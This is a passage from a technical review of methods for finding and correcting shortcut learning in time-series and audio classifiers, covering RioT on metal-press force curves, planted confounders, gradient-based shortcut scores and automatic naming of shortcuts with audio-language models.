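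Ghitu and colleagues address a similar weakness in penalties on the plain gradient. They penalise the largest gradient they can find, or an upper bound on it, as the masked values vary within a set range. They tested this on handwritten digits with a corner patch whose shade indicated the digit during training. Accuracy in the worst group was 22.4% with ordinary training, 85.4% with the plain gradient penalty and 94.7% with their strictest version. Both penalties used the same masks and labels, so the plain one had left some of the shortcut in place.

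The perfect correlation between speed and defect in the training data makes all of this harder. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) examined penalties meant to reduce a model's use of a shortcut variable. The penalties quickly became less effective as the shortcut became more correlated with relevant concepts that nobody had identified. One common penalty, which favours models with few inputs, even moved all the weight to the shortcut, because that one variable could replace two. RioT has an advantage because its mask marks where the shortcut is. But nobody has specified what a torn part looks like, and no training curve shows a defect at low speed.

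A further experiment would separate some of these explanations by overwriting the four regions with the same values in every curve before training, so that the model could not use them. A score near 0.82 would mean the penalty had worked about as well as deletion, while a clearly higher score would mean the penalty had left some reliance on the marked regions.

### When the explanation improves more than the model

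Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, ran a comparison of this kind on images. They placed pictures of clothes on photographs and planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the class of garment in up to 95% of the training images. They measured how well networks recognised the clothes when the shortcut was assigned at random.

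Two of their training methods act on attributions, and one of these penalises attributions outside the garment much as RioT penalises those inside the mask. These methods increased the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but increased accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Showing the network only the garment during training raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. This worked best for the square and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the class, and less well for the colour cast, which also covers the garment.

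The gain on the press was 16 points, ten times the largest average gain from penalising attributions in these images. The figures are not directly comparable, because the press test reverses the shortcut, while the image test only randomises it and so leaves less to gain. The press mask also has a basis in physics, and Dembinsky and colleagues accept that penalties on attributions can be useful when the mask has a causal basis. The test accuracy on the press is good evidence that the model's behaviour changed, but the cleaner attribution maps are much weaker evidence because training had just optimised them.

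This affects the second round of the loop. Dembinsky and colleagues found that the improvement in the maps carried over to other gradient-based explanations, but less reliably to methods that hide or vary parts of the input. A marked region can therefore disappear from the Integrated Gradients map while the model still uses it. Anyone who repeats the loop should also explain the revised model with a second method, such as overwriting each region and checking whether the output changes.

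### Who decides that a region is wrong?

Kraus and colleagues write that the press results show RioT's effectiveness in "real-world scenarios where not all shortcuts are initially known". The experiment mostly imitates such a scenario, because the expert could name all four regions from the physics without looking at any model. Masking two of them first shows what would happen to someone with an incomplete list, but not that this person would find the missing regions.

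Suppose an engineer has never thought of speed as a problem. The first explanation highlights the start and end of deep drawing, the step in which the parts tear. These regions seem to be the right ones, so the engineer would probably approve the model without a second round. Kraus and colleagues write that "with domain knowledge" these regions clearly should not affect the output, but to see this, the engineer would already have to know what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

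The outer regions might have raised more doubt, because no metal tears when the blank holder lifts off. But an engineer who knew about the altered springs could still find a harmless reason for the model to use those regions. The attributions do give engineers a short list of questions. Asking why a model uses the moment of lift-off is much easier than working out which of 4,096 points might depend on something unwanted. That question could be enough to make an engineer who knows the machine well consider speed, if they hadn't already.

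The loop has no built-in stopping point either. Kraus and colleagues could tell that 0.13 was missing because they had the matched split for comparison. Engineers with only the confounded runs would have seen a training accuracy of 0.95 and a map with no obviously wrong regions, so they would have had no reason to continue.

### Feedback from rules and other models

In the first version of the paper, human experts supplied the masks. In the 2025 version, Kraus and colleagues write that rules, automated methods or large pretrained models could also supply them, and suggest a language model or a program that clusters explanations and looks for outliers. They warn that automatic feedback loses some precision and can introduce new errors if it does not fit the task. The training loss accepts a mask from any source, but the expert supplied the mask for the press, and the masks for the public series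 came from the known positions of the planted patterns. Neither case tests whether an automatic source can recognise a confounder that its designers had not considered.

*Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* describes an automatic check that needs neither an expert nor test data. For each class, a program averages the gradient of the training loss over all series at each moment, and flags the class if a single moment accounts for more than 15% of the total. When every training series of one class had a spike at the start, the check flagged that class in 19 of 24 datasets. It flagged nothing in the same datasets without the spike. The check would fail on the press data. If the influence of speed were spread evenly over the 1,090 marked points, each would account for less than 0.1% of the total.

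In *PhysAttNet*, Saadallah, Tjus and colleagues (2026) object that RioT and similar methods depend on extra supervision, such as marked explanations. They use general rules about physical signals instead. Their network forecasts cutting forces in milling and flares from distant galaxies. During training, a penalty encourages the network to give weight to smooth stretches around peaks, change that weight gradually over time, and concentrate it on short intervals. The penalty improved the forecasts without anyone marking a curve.

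Such rules can keep a model from reacting to isolated noise, but they don't account for speed. A press model could follow all of them and still rely on the height of a peak that friction changes at high speed. Someone could write a rule to prevent this only if they already knew that speed affects the peak.

### Sparse and wrong marks

Kraus and colleagues also tested how much feedback RioT needs and how much of it can be wrong. They did this on public series with planted patterns, not on the press. The appendix to the first version gives the results for the same type of network as on the press, when a short class-specific wave replaced part of each training series:

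| Share of training series with a mask | Fault Detection A | Ford A | Ford B | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

Masks on 5% of the series give at least 60% of the full improvement in every column, and nearly all of it for Sleep. The squared error of energy use forecasts follows a similar pattern, falling from 1.19 without masks to 0.60 with masks on 5% of the series and 0.52 with all the masks.

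This result is useful for anyone who pays experts by the hour. It makes sense because the planted wave looks the same in every series of a class, so a network that stops using it in some of them will probably stop using it in the others. On the press, 5% would be about 58 curves, but marking fewer curves would save little work there because one mask fits them all. The hard part was knowing what to mark, and that takes the same knowledge for 5% of the curves as for all of them.

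To test the effect of wrong feedback, Kraus and colleagues marked random moments or frequencies instead of the planted pattern. Performance declined only slightly when up to 10% of the marks were wrong. Random errors are the least harmful kind because they fall in a different place each time and largely cancel out over a dataset. An expert's errors would repeat, and on the press any mistake in the mask is the same in all 2,264 curves. After testing damaged masks, Ghitu and colleagues advise practitioners to prioritize the quality of masks over their number.

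## Patterns planted in public time series

Nobody can measure exactly how much the shortcut reduced accuracy on the press, because the same curves don't exist without the marks of speed. Planting a confounder avoids this problem. Researchers take public recordings, add a pattern that correlates with the label, and train one model on the original series and another on the altered ones. They then test both on the same unaltered data, so any large difference comes from the pattern. Kraus and colleagues tested RioT mostly this way, on seven public datasets.

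### Four ways to plant a pattern

Four of the datasets are for classification and come from the UCR archive, a large public collection of time series: Fault Detection A, Ford A, Ford B and Sleep. In the simplest recipe, a wave replaces a stretch of every training series, and its frequency depends on the class:

s(t) = A · sin((2 + j) · π · t),

where j is the number of the class, A is the amplitude and t is the position in the stretch. In the published formula, t takes the values 0, 1, 2 and so on. The sine of any whole multiple of π is zero, so every class would get the same flat line. The formula works if t runs from 0 to 1 over the stretch. The wave then completes one cycle in class 0, one and a half in class 1, and two in class 2.

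Kraus and colleagues plant a confounder that has no position in time by adding a similar, small-amplitude wave to the whole series.

The other three datasets are for forecasting. The model receives T past values, x₁ to x_T, and has to predict the next W values, y₁ to y_W. There is no class for a pattern to match, so the experimenters copy the answer into the past:

x′ = (y₁, …, y_W, x_W₊₁, …, x_T).

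A model can now forecast perfectly by repeating the start of its input. A faulty connection could create a similar pattern by duplicating packets of data.

Because the training windows overlap, only every second window contains its own answer, and the windows in between can contain parts of a neighbour's answer. A diagram in the extended version of the paper, *Revising Time Series Models by Constraining their Explanations*, shows this for nine-value windows that start six steps apart. The second window should end with values 12, 13 and 14 of the series, but it ends with values 21, 22 and 23, which are the answer to the third window. The mask for the second window is empty. Some of the damage from this recipe may therefore come from corrupted inputs rather than a shortcut.

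The last recipe adds an impulse of fixed height at every k-th step of the training data, both in the past values and in the values to be forecast. Kraus and colleagues compare it to a water-flow sensor beside a defective roller that jolts the pipe at regular intervals. This shortcut is unusual because forecasting the impulses is correct during training. The model makes errors later, when it still forecasts impulses that no longer occur.

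### Damage and repair

On Fault Detection A, they tested the type of convolutional network they had used on the press and a larger one, OFA, which builds on a pretrained language model. The table gives balanced accuracies on the unaltered test data:

| Training on Fault Detection A | Convolutional network | OFA |
|---|---|---|
| Original series | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Wave in a stretch | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Wave in a stretch, early stopping | 0.91 | 0.67 |
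| Wave in a stretch, RioT | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Wave over the whole series | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Wave over the whole series, early stopping | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Wave over the whole series, RioT | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Early stopping, which ends training once the model stops improving on validation data, needs no masks but does need validation data without the confounder. For the convolutional network with a planted stretch, it does almost as well as RioT (0.91 against 0.93, each with a standard deviation of 0.03), so RioT's improvement from 0.74 to 0.93 is weak evidence that masks are necessary. The OFA results are much stronger evidence.

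RioT did less well with the wave over the whole series in Ford B. The convolutional network scored 0.76 after training on the original series, 0.60 after training with the wave, and 0.65 after correction. Kraus and colleagues suspect that masking a frequency sometimes also hides information the model needs.

A model will not necessarily use a planted pattern. The forecasting network N-BEATS had a squared error of 0.47 on one dataset without the impulses and 0.46 with them. Another network, TiDE, had an error of 0.26 on energy data without impulses, 0.34 with them, and 0.21 after correction, which is lower than without the impulses. Kraus and colleagues suggest that the impulses made the training data more varied. The penalty may also improve forecasts by restraining the model in a general way, wherever the mask lies. This would fit their finding that forecasts with the copied answer still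 improved notably when much of the mask was random. Training a model on the original series with a random mask would show how much of the gain is unrelated to shortcuts.

They also tried a model that is easier to interpret. They extracted 20 shapelets, short shapes that help tell the classes apart, from the altered Ford A series and trained a classifier on them. Four of the shapelets covered the planted wave, and the classifier relied mainly on those four. Someone looking through the 20 shapelets would have a fair chance of noticing a wave that doesn't belong there, without knowing about it in advance.

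### A Fourier transform of the explanation

An explanation over time hardly shows a wave that runs through the whole series, so RioT also explains models over frequencies. The Fourier transform rewrites a series of N values as a sum of waves with 0, 1, 2 or more cycles per recording, and gives the strength and timing of each wave as a complex number. Kraus and colleagues apply it to the attribution. They compute the scores over time, e(x), treat these scores as if they were a signal, and transform them into ê(x). The penalty has the same form as the one over time:

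L_fr = (1/D) Σₓ Σₖ [(Re êₖ(x) · aₖ)² + (Im êₖ(x) · bₖ)²].

Here k is the number of cycles, and aₖ and bₖ are the mask values (1 or 0) for the real and imaginary parts of êₖ.

However, the Fourier transform of an attribution is not the attribution of the frequencies. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives moment n the score xₙgₙ, where gₙ is the gradient at that moment, averaged along the path. To score frequencies instead, write the recording as a sum of waves, so that xₙ = Σₖ wₖ(n), and imagine a volume control for each wave. Going from the baseline to the recording means turning up all the controls together, from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, turning up control k changes the output F at the rate Σₙ wₖ(n) · ∂F/∂xₙ. Averaged over the whole path, this gives wave k the score

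Rₖ = Σₙ wₖ(n) · gₙ.

These scores add up to Σₙ xₙgₙ, the total change in the output. The Fourier transform of the attribution is

êₖ = (1/√N) Σₙ xₙ · gₙ · e^(−2πikn/N).

The formula for Rₖ multiplies the gradient by wave k alone, while the formula for êₖ multiplies it by the entire recording and then measures wave k in the product. This distinction matters because multiplying two waves produces new waves at the sum and difference of their frequencies.

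Suppose a model measures how much of a five-cycle wave a recording contains, and the recording is exactly that wave, cₙ = cos(2π · 5n/N). The output is 1 and the gradient is gₙ = (2/N)cₙ, so R₅ is correctly 1 and every other Rₖ is 0. The scores over time are (2/N)cₙ² = (1/N)(1 + cos(2π · 10n/N)). Their Fourier transform has peaks at zero and ten cycles but is zero at five, so a mask on the five-cycle wave would produce no penalty even though the model uses only that wave.

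RioT avoids this failure because it multiplies the gradient by |xₙ| instead of xₙ. In the example, the scores over time become (2/N)|cₙ|cₙ. Their strongest frequency component is at five cycles, and another at fifteen cycles is a fifth as strong.

The modified version has a different fault, which is that its map can peak at a frequency absent from the recording. When the same model is given a pure eight-cycle wave, its output and every Rₖ are 0, because the recording contains nothing that the model measures. RioT's map still has its highest peak at five cycles, three quarters as high as before. This happens because |xₙ| is positive on average, so the gradient's frequencies pass into the product whatever the recording contains. In this simple model, RioT's map therefore mostly shows which frequencies the model is sensitive to.

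This may even help the penalty, since it makes the model less sensitive to the planted wave in general. It probably explains why the correction works as well as it does. But it is a drawback for a person searching one recording for an unknown confounder, because the map can highlight a hum that isn't in the recording.

### Scoring the frequencies themselves

Kraus and colleagues adapted their frequency explanation from *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023), whose method does compute Rₖ. It adds virtual inspection layers to the front of a trained network. One layer converts the recording into frequencies and the next converts it back, so the network receives the same input as before, but an attribution method can now score the frequencies between the two layers. If scores over time already exist, the program only has to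 divide each by xₙ (plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero) to recover gₙ, then apply the formula for Rₖ. The adaptation in RioT leaves out this division.

Kechris and colleagues extended Integrated Gradients to any transform that a program can invert and differentiate, and showed that for the Fourier transform their method is equivalent to a virtual inspection layer. Rezaei and colleagues also attached an inverse transform to the front of the model. They rejected the alternative of transforming the attribution because it would not have revealed the dominant frequency in their artificial series.

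Separate explanations over time and frequency can also be checked against each other. No signal can be concentrated in both time and frequency, so two explanations that are both highly concentrated must show different features of the recording. RioT's two maps can never both be highly concentrated, because one is the transform of the other. In practice the check rarely triggers, at least with Integrated Gradients. Rezaei and colleagues applied it to series that contained both a distinctive shape and a dominant frequency, and it flagged 40% of them for one combination of network and class but at most 4% for the other combinations they list.

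*FreqRISE* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) scores frequencies without using gradients. It removes a random half of the frequencies from a recording, converts the rest back into a time series and runs the model on it. After 3,000 such runs, each frequency's score is the average output over the runs that kept it. The method was tested on artificial series made of many waves, where the label depended only on which of four known frequencies were present. When the training data had little noise, all methods ranked the right frequencies highest almost every time. With more noise, FreqRISE still found all of them, while virtual inspection layers found 52.4% with Integrated Gradients and 63.8% with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. FreqRISE needs thousands of runs per recording, and it gives every frequency a low background score, so the user has to choose a threshold below which to ignore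 scores.

Vielhaben and colleagues also tested their method on a planted confounder. They added pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, to recordings of people saying "zero" and left the other nine digits unchanged. The trained network then classified 98% of noisy recordings as "zero", whatever the digit. The scores over time showed this only faintly, in the silence before and after the word. The scores over frequencies were concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was, whereas for a normal network they followed the pitch of the voice and its overtones.

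Another option is a forecasting model that learns a set of frequencies and gives each a share of the forecast, as *FreqLens* (2026) describes. On traffic and weather data, users can compare the learned frequencies with known periods, such as a day, and an unexpected period would stand out.

### Two shortcuts at once

The press data left open whether correcting one shortcut pushes a model towards another. Kraus and colleagues tested this on Sleep, a set of brain recordings that people have sorted into stages of sleep. They planted a wave in a stretch of each training series and another over its whole length:

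| Masked patterns | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Wave in a stretch | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Wave over the whole series | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Nothing planted | 0.68 | 0.62 |

With only the stretch masked, the network's test accuracy was 0.24, close to the 0.27 it scored when the wave over the whole series was the only planted pattern, so it had apparently switched to the remaining shortcut, the wave. Masking both patterns raised the test accuracy to 0.48. But the training accuracy fell well below the 0.68 of a network trained on the original series, so the two penalties together probably suppressed some real evidence too.

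The balanced accuracy of 0.04 on Sleep is worse than guessing. The dataset has fewer than ten classes, so a model that always gave the same answer would score at least 0.11. The test series contain no planted waves, but something in them repeatedly led the network to the wrong class. One possible cause is that the stages of sleep differ in the frequency of the brain's own waves. A network that has learned to recognise a class by a planted wave may mistake a natural wave of similar frequency for it.

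This result could mislead a team looking for unknown confounders. If they found the wave over the whole series and masked it, they would see test accuracy drop from 0.10 to 0.04. They might reasonably conclude that they had masked the wrong thing and undo the correction, even though the mask was right and a second confounder was hiding its benefit. Training accuracy is a better clue. It stayed at 1.00, on a task where a network without shortcuts reaches only 0.68, but the team would need some idea of how hard the task is to recognize that 1.00 is too high.

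The effect of masking depends on the data. When Kraus and colleagues planted both the copied answer and the impulses in the energy data, masking either one alone helped. TiDE's squared error fell from 0.74 to 0.61 with the copy masked, to 0.55 with the impulses masked, and to 0.47 with both masked.

### A score for single spikes

The automatic check in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* flags a class if a single moment has too large a share of the gradient. Its score, the Shortcut Aggregate Gradient or SAG, starts with the average gradient at each moment t over the n training series of a class:

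δₜ = |(1/n) Σᵢ ∂L/∂xᵢₜ|,

where L is the training loss and xᵢₜ is the value of series i at moment t. The score is the largest of these averages as a share of their sum:

SAG = maxₜ δₜ / Σₜ δₜ.

In GunPoint, a two-class dataset of hand movements, a spike planted at the start of one class's training series lowered a network's accuracy from 90% to 49%. The researchers planted such spikes in 40 datasets and tested the check on the 24 where the spike clearly did harm. It found 19 of the 24 spikes (79%) and raised no false alarms on the originals.

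The program succeeds because it averages the gradients before taking the absolute value. At the moment of the spike, a higher value makes the class more likely in every series, so the gradients have the same sign and don't cancel when averaged. At other moments, the signs vary from series to series, so the gradients largely cancel.

The check would miss a pattern whose position varies between series. If the spike fell on a random one of 100 points in each series, its influence would be spread over all 100 averages, and each would hold about 1% of the total. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* uses a confounder of this kind, with coughs chosen from a set of 40 and placed at random points in the utterances. The check also misses patterns spread over many points, like the marks of speed on the press, even if they never move. Calculating the gradients for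 frequencies instead of points in time might reveal a wave that spans the whole series, provided that it starts at the same point of its cycle in every series.

The threshold of 0.15 seems to have been chosen using the same data as the results. It is just above the highest score on an original dataset, 0.1457, and the paper describes no separate datasets for choosing it. As a rough check using the published scores, suppose the threshold for each original dataset were set just above the highest score among the other 23. The threshold for the dataset that scored 0.1457 would be about 0.104, which would produce a false alarm. The results for the other datasets would not change. One false alarm in 24 datasets is a fairer estimate than zero, and still a good result.

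That dataset, ItalyPowerDemand, is also the shortest, with 24 points per series. If the gradients were perfectly even, its score would be 1/24, about 0.04, while a 900-point series would score about 0.001. Using a single threshold for all lengths therefore makes false alarms more likely on short series and missed spikes more likely on long ones. Making the threshold depend on length would be an easy improvement.

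After the spike was planted in one class, the check also flagged the other, unaltered class in four of the 24 datasets. This is less of an error than it seems, because with only two classes, the absence of a spike is evidence for the unaltered class. A network that uses the spike is therefore sensitive, in both classes, to the moment when it would occur.

In the 16 excluded datasets, the spike was present but did no clear harm, so a good shortcut detector should rarely report a shortcut there. Without SAG's scores on these datasets, it is hard to know whether SAG responds to the model's reliance on the spike or just to the spike.

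### From planted patterns to natural ones

Planted patterns are most useful for ruling methods out. A spike at the same position in every series of one class and in none of the other is about as easy to find as a confounder can be. A method that misses it in a fifth of cases will probably miss a larger share of natural confounders. Finding a planted pattern is much weaker evidence that a method will find natural ones, because researchers tend to plant patterns their method can represent. SAG looks for a single influential moment and was tested on a single spike, and RioT's frequency penalty was tested on a wave. The coughs are more like natural confounders because they vary in sound and position.

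A planted pattern is also easier to separate from the real signal than a naturally occurring confounder, because the experimenters know where the pattern begins and ends and can mask it exactly. On the press, the effects of speed and the defect on the signal may overlap.

The original data may also contain confounders. On Ford B without any planted pattern, the convolutional network scored 0.93 in training and 0.76 in the test, and Kraus and colleagues point to a known difference between the two sets of recordings. Their mask covers only the planted wave, so any shortcut already in Ford B would be treated as legitimate evidence, and a correction that pushed the model towards it might look like a success.

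Methods that do well on planted patterns have also found suspicious behaviour where nobody had planted a pattern. Kechris and colleagues scored how important each frequency was to a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. In a recording where the estimate was wrong by 27 beats per minute, the scores were highest at frequencies unrelated to the heart, probably caused by movement. To check the scores, they removed the highest-scoring 3% of frequencies from each recording. This changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 9 when they removed randomly chosen frequencies.

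Vielhaben and colleagues examined a network that sorts heartbeats into five types. For 44.3% of the test beats, the highest score was at frequency zero, which is the average level of the recording. Cardiologists judge a beat by the shape and timing of its peaks, so the researchers concluded that the network had learned a shortcut that was not visible in the scores over time.

They may well be right, but this time there was no known answer to check against. The data preparation had padded every beat to 1.5 seconds, so the average level may partly reflect how long the beat lasted, and two of the five types include beats that come too early. Subtracting the average from every recording would show whether the network needs it, but a cardiologist would have to judge whether the network should use it.

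## Everyday sounds: naming a shortcut without knowing it in advance

When an explanation marks part of an everyday sound, anyone can listen to that part and some language models can describe it in words, whereas a marked part of a heartbeat or a force curve needs a specialist to interpret it. Bolaños and colleagues used such models to search for shortcuts automatically, without anyone having to suspect a particular shortcut beforehand. Their program collects the moments that most influence a sound classifier, captions them, and returns a few words for each class. If the words for "applause" include "laughter", the classifier may be using laughter as a shortcut.

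### Choosing clips instead of editing them

To test the program, they needed classifiers with known shortcuts, so they created confounders by selecting clips from AudioSet Strong, a collection of ten-second excerpts from video soundtracks. *The Benefit Of Temporally-Strong Labels In Audio Event Classification* (Hershey, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) describes how annotators marked the timing of every sound they heard to within about 0.1 seconds. For the original AudioSet, annotators had judged only 2 to 15 possible labels per clip, so a missing label did not mean that the sound was absent. The newer labels make it possible to select clips of applause with or without laughter.

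Bolaños and colleagues paired five target sounds with sounds that often accompany them: applause with laughter, birds with wind, dogs with clocks, cars with male speech, and liquids with female speech. For each pair, they made a confounded dataset and a clean one, each with 500 clips of every target sound. In the confounded dataset for applause, every applause clip contains laughter and no other clip does. The clean dataset has the same clips for the other four classes, but its applause clips contain no laughter. They trained a separate network on each of the ten datasets and held out 50 clips per class for testing.

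Instead of selecting clips, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) mixed sounds together in *SpurAudio*. They added background sounds to clips at 8 decibels below the foreground, and kept 16,378 of 50,116 mixtures after a quality check. Mixing can put the same applause on any background, so a change in the score can only come from the background. Selection lacks this control, because applause with laughter may come from a comedy show and applause without it from a concert, where the room and the microphones also differ. However, the sounds in selected clips overlap as they do in real life. Selection also requires a label for the confounder, so it can't test for one that nobody labels, such as the hum of a recording device.

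### Which shortcuts the networks learned

In the table, recall is the average of the share of target clips the network recognises and the share of other clips it doesn't mistake for the target. A network that never answered "liquid" would score 0.5 on liquids.

| Target and accompanying sound | Confounded network, test with the sound | Confounded network, test without it | Clean network, test with the sound | Clean network, test without it |
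|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.801 | 0.899 |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.856 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.762 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.807 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 | 0.829 |

The 0.268 drop in the average understates the drop for liquids, because the non-liquid clips are the same in both tests and the entire drop comes from the liquid clips. The share of liquid clips the network recognised must have fallen by twice as much, or about 27 of the 50 clips. Without a woman's voice, it recognised at most 46% of them.

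Bolaños and colleagues count a shortcut as learned if the confounded network does significantly better with the accompanying sound than without it. Four pairs meet this criterion, but the pairing of dogs with clocks does not.

The criterion assumes that target clips with and without the accompanying sound are equally hard, but the clean networks' scores suggest they are not. The clean bird network had no wind in its training data, yet it scored 0.083 higher on birds with wind than on birds without it. That is nearly half of the confounded network's difference of 0.176, so wind is the least certain of the four shortcuts. The correction for applause goes the other way, because the clean network found clips with laughter harder. The confounded network therefore probably relied on laughter more than its drop of 0.075 suggests. These corrections are rough, because most of the scores have a margin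 of error of 0.06 or 0.07.

### From an importance curve to a word

The program then processes each network as follows:

1. Explain the network's output for each clip by hiding 100-millisecond segments, which gives a curve of importance over time. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, the same explainer located the coughs planted in "happy" speech with an AUC of 0.92.
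2. Silence everything except the most important tenth of the clip. About one second of sound remains, often in scattered fragments.
3. Give the result to six audio-language models, which take sound as input and answer in text, and ask each to describe what it contains.
4. For each of the six, have a text-only language model read the captions of 30 clips per class and write five concepts for the class. Its instructions are to merge synonyms and keep only concepts that recur within the class and are absent from the others.
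5. Keep a concept if at least three of the six captioning models led to an equivalent one.

These are the concepts that passed the vote for each target class, with the number of captioning models behind them:

| Target and accompanying sound | Clean network | Confounded network |
|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | Beep (4), applause (3), crowd noise (3), explosion (3) | Laughter (5), applause (4) |
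| Dog, clock | Dog barking (6), animal sounds (3) | Dog barking (6), sneezing (4), grunting (4), whimpering (4) |
| Bird, wind | Bird chirping (6) | Bird chirping (4), continuous sound (3) |
| Car, male speech | Car engine (4), vehicle horn (3) | Male speech (5), car engine (4) |
| Liquid, female speech | Water flowing (5) | Speaking (4), water splashing (3) |

The program named three of the four shortcuts, and it gave none of those names for the clean twin. For birds, it found only "continuous sound", which is still a useful lead because a person who played the fragments would probably recognise wind.

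One captioning model, Audio Flamingo Next, led to the concept "wind", but the other five didn't, so the vote removed it. Used alone, this model produced the expected concept for all ten networks, more than the vote did. Someone with an unknown confounder couldn't know in advance which model to trust, so the vote is a reasonable default. Listing the concepts that lost the vote as weaker leads would take little extra work.

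### "Crowd noise" and "beep"

By the study's scoring, the clean networks raised no false alarms, because none of their concepts named the excluded sound. An engineer who saw only the list for applause might still see a false alarm, because "beep" has more votes than "applause" even though nobody planted a beep.

Bolaños and colleagues checked the labels of the 30 applause clips. Twenty-one had labels related to crowds, and 15 had labels related to music, which can sound like a beep when cut into fragments. The researchers present both concepts as evidence that the program can discover shortcuts nobody planted.

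The labels show that the captioning models were responding to something real, but not that the network used it. In the earlier test with coughs, even the emotion classifier trained without planted coughs gave some importance to a cough, probably because it had rarely encountered one. A sound can therefore influence the output because it is unusual, even if the network never learned it as a shortcut. Crowd noise is also hard to label as a shortcut because a crowd clapping is itself a crowd noise, so someone has to decide whether it counts as part of the task.

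Music is the more plausible shortcut, since it often precedes applause and is clearly a different sound. It would help to compare the network's recall on applause with and without music, and to add music to dog clips to see whether the network labels them "applause".

Other concepts in the table are captioning errors. The "explosion" was applause, and the "sneezing" was a small dog's high-pitched cry. Voting removes errors only if the captioning models make them independently. If each of six models had a 10% chance of inventing the same concept, at least three would agree only 1.6% of the time. But "sneezing" came from four of the six, so the same sound can mislead several models in the same way. Three of the six also belong to one family, Audio Flamingo and its relatives, so that family alone can supply the three votes needed to pass a concept.

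Invented sounds are common in these captions. In *From Attention to Semantics*, Sun, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested two of the same models on AudioSet Strong. They found that 38.7% of the sound events named by Audio Flamingo 3, and 31.1% of those named by Qwen2.5-Omni, were not in the recording. These are the two models that agreed most often with the final vote. Silencing parts of a clip can also distort captions. In one example, Audio Flamingo 3 reported a goat that wasn't there. When Sun and colleagues silenced the moments it had attended to most for the goat, the goat disappeared from the caption, but so did running water that was in the recording.

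A comparison group would remove some of these errors. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look for unexpected associations in image search by comparing captions of the top-ranked images with captions of the whole collection. Suppose the captioning model mentions a thing with probability α when it is present and β when it is absent. The expected difference between the two groups is then

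observed difference = (α − β) × true difference.

Suppose captions mention something 60% of the time when it is present (α = 0.6) and 20% of the time when it is absent (β = 0.2). If it is present in 50% of one group and 10% of the other, the captions mention it in 40% and 24%. The difference shrinks from 40 percentage points to 16, but the same group still has the higher rate. This holds whenever α is larger than β and both are the same in the two groups.

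For applause, the comparison group could be random fragments of the same clips, cut in the same way. If "beep" were more common in the captions of the important fragments than in those of the random ones, that would be better evidence that the network responds to the music. Equal frequency would reflect music that happens to be in the clips.

### Signals without everyday names

The program works because people have a word for laughter, and captioning models have learned it. People have few such words for patterns in vibration and force curves. *TimeCap (2026)*, a captioning program for wearable sensors, uses the three levels of description introduced by *SensorLM (2025)*: statistics such as averages, structure such as trends and spikes, and meaning such as walking or sleep. A structural caption for the metal press might be "the force falls unusually steeply between points 3,250 and 3,550".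 This could be accurate for many curves, but it wouldn't mention speed.

Training a captioning model on the machine's own signals helps only partly. *AeroGPT (2025)* adapts an audio-language model to diagnose faults in aircraft-engine bearings. Public bearing data have only numerical labels, so the paper fills sentence templates to produce 36,053 descriptions of vibration recordings. A model trained this way learns to describe what the templates cover. If no template mentions the test rig, the model is unlikely to mention it, even if the classifier recognises the rig.

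*Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2025) introduces another option, which doesn't use words. ECLAD-ts groups moments that produce similar activity inside a network and highlights each group on the curves. In one artificial dataset, a shape interrupted the background in one class but not in the other. The network classified every validation series correctly, and the highlights showed that it relied mainly on the uninterrupted background rather than the shape. Holzapfel and colleagues also tested ECLAD-ts on the press recordings, so at least one group outside Darmstadt has used P2S.

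Highlights still need interpretation, and in a factory the machine's log could help. A program could measure the slope, height and main frequency of each highlighted stretch, then check which logged conditions vary with them. If the slope at lift-off varied with the stroke rate, the program could take the label "speed" from the log instead of a caption. This could reveal an unsuspected condition, but only if it was in the log.

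### Proposing a shortcut and then testing it

Bolaños and colleagues leave the final judgement to a person. *UNMASK* adds an automatic test for text classifiers. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a rule a program can check, such as whether a sentence contains "never". Statistical tests keep the rules that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits examples so that the rule no longer holds but the meaning stays the same, and the method measures how much the classifier's output changes.

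The method found ten such rules in data for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The edits showed that the classifiers BERT and RoBERTa used nine and six of them, respectively. Neither classifier used one rule with an odds ratio of about 10, even though it was far more strongly associated with the label than many real shortcuts are. The "beep" finding lacks a test of this kind, and the equivalent for sound would be adding music to dog clips.

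Rules also don't need everyday names. For example, it is easy to check whether the slope of a force curve between points 800 and 950 is above a threshold, though changing that slope without making the curve unrealistic would be harder than editing a sentence. *UNMASK* still can't find a shortcut that nobody can express as a rule, such as a style of writing.

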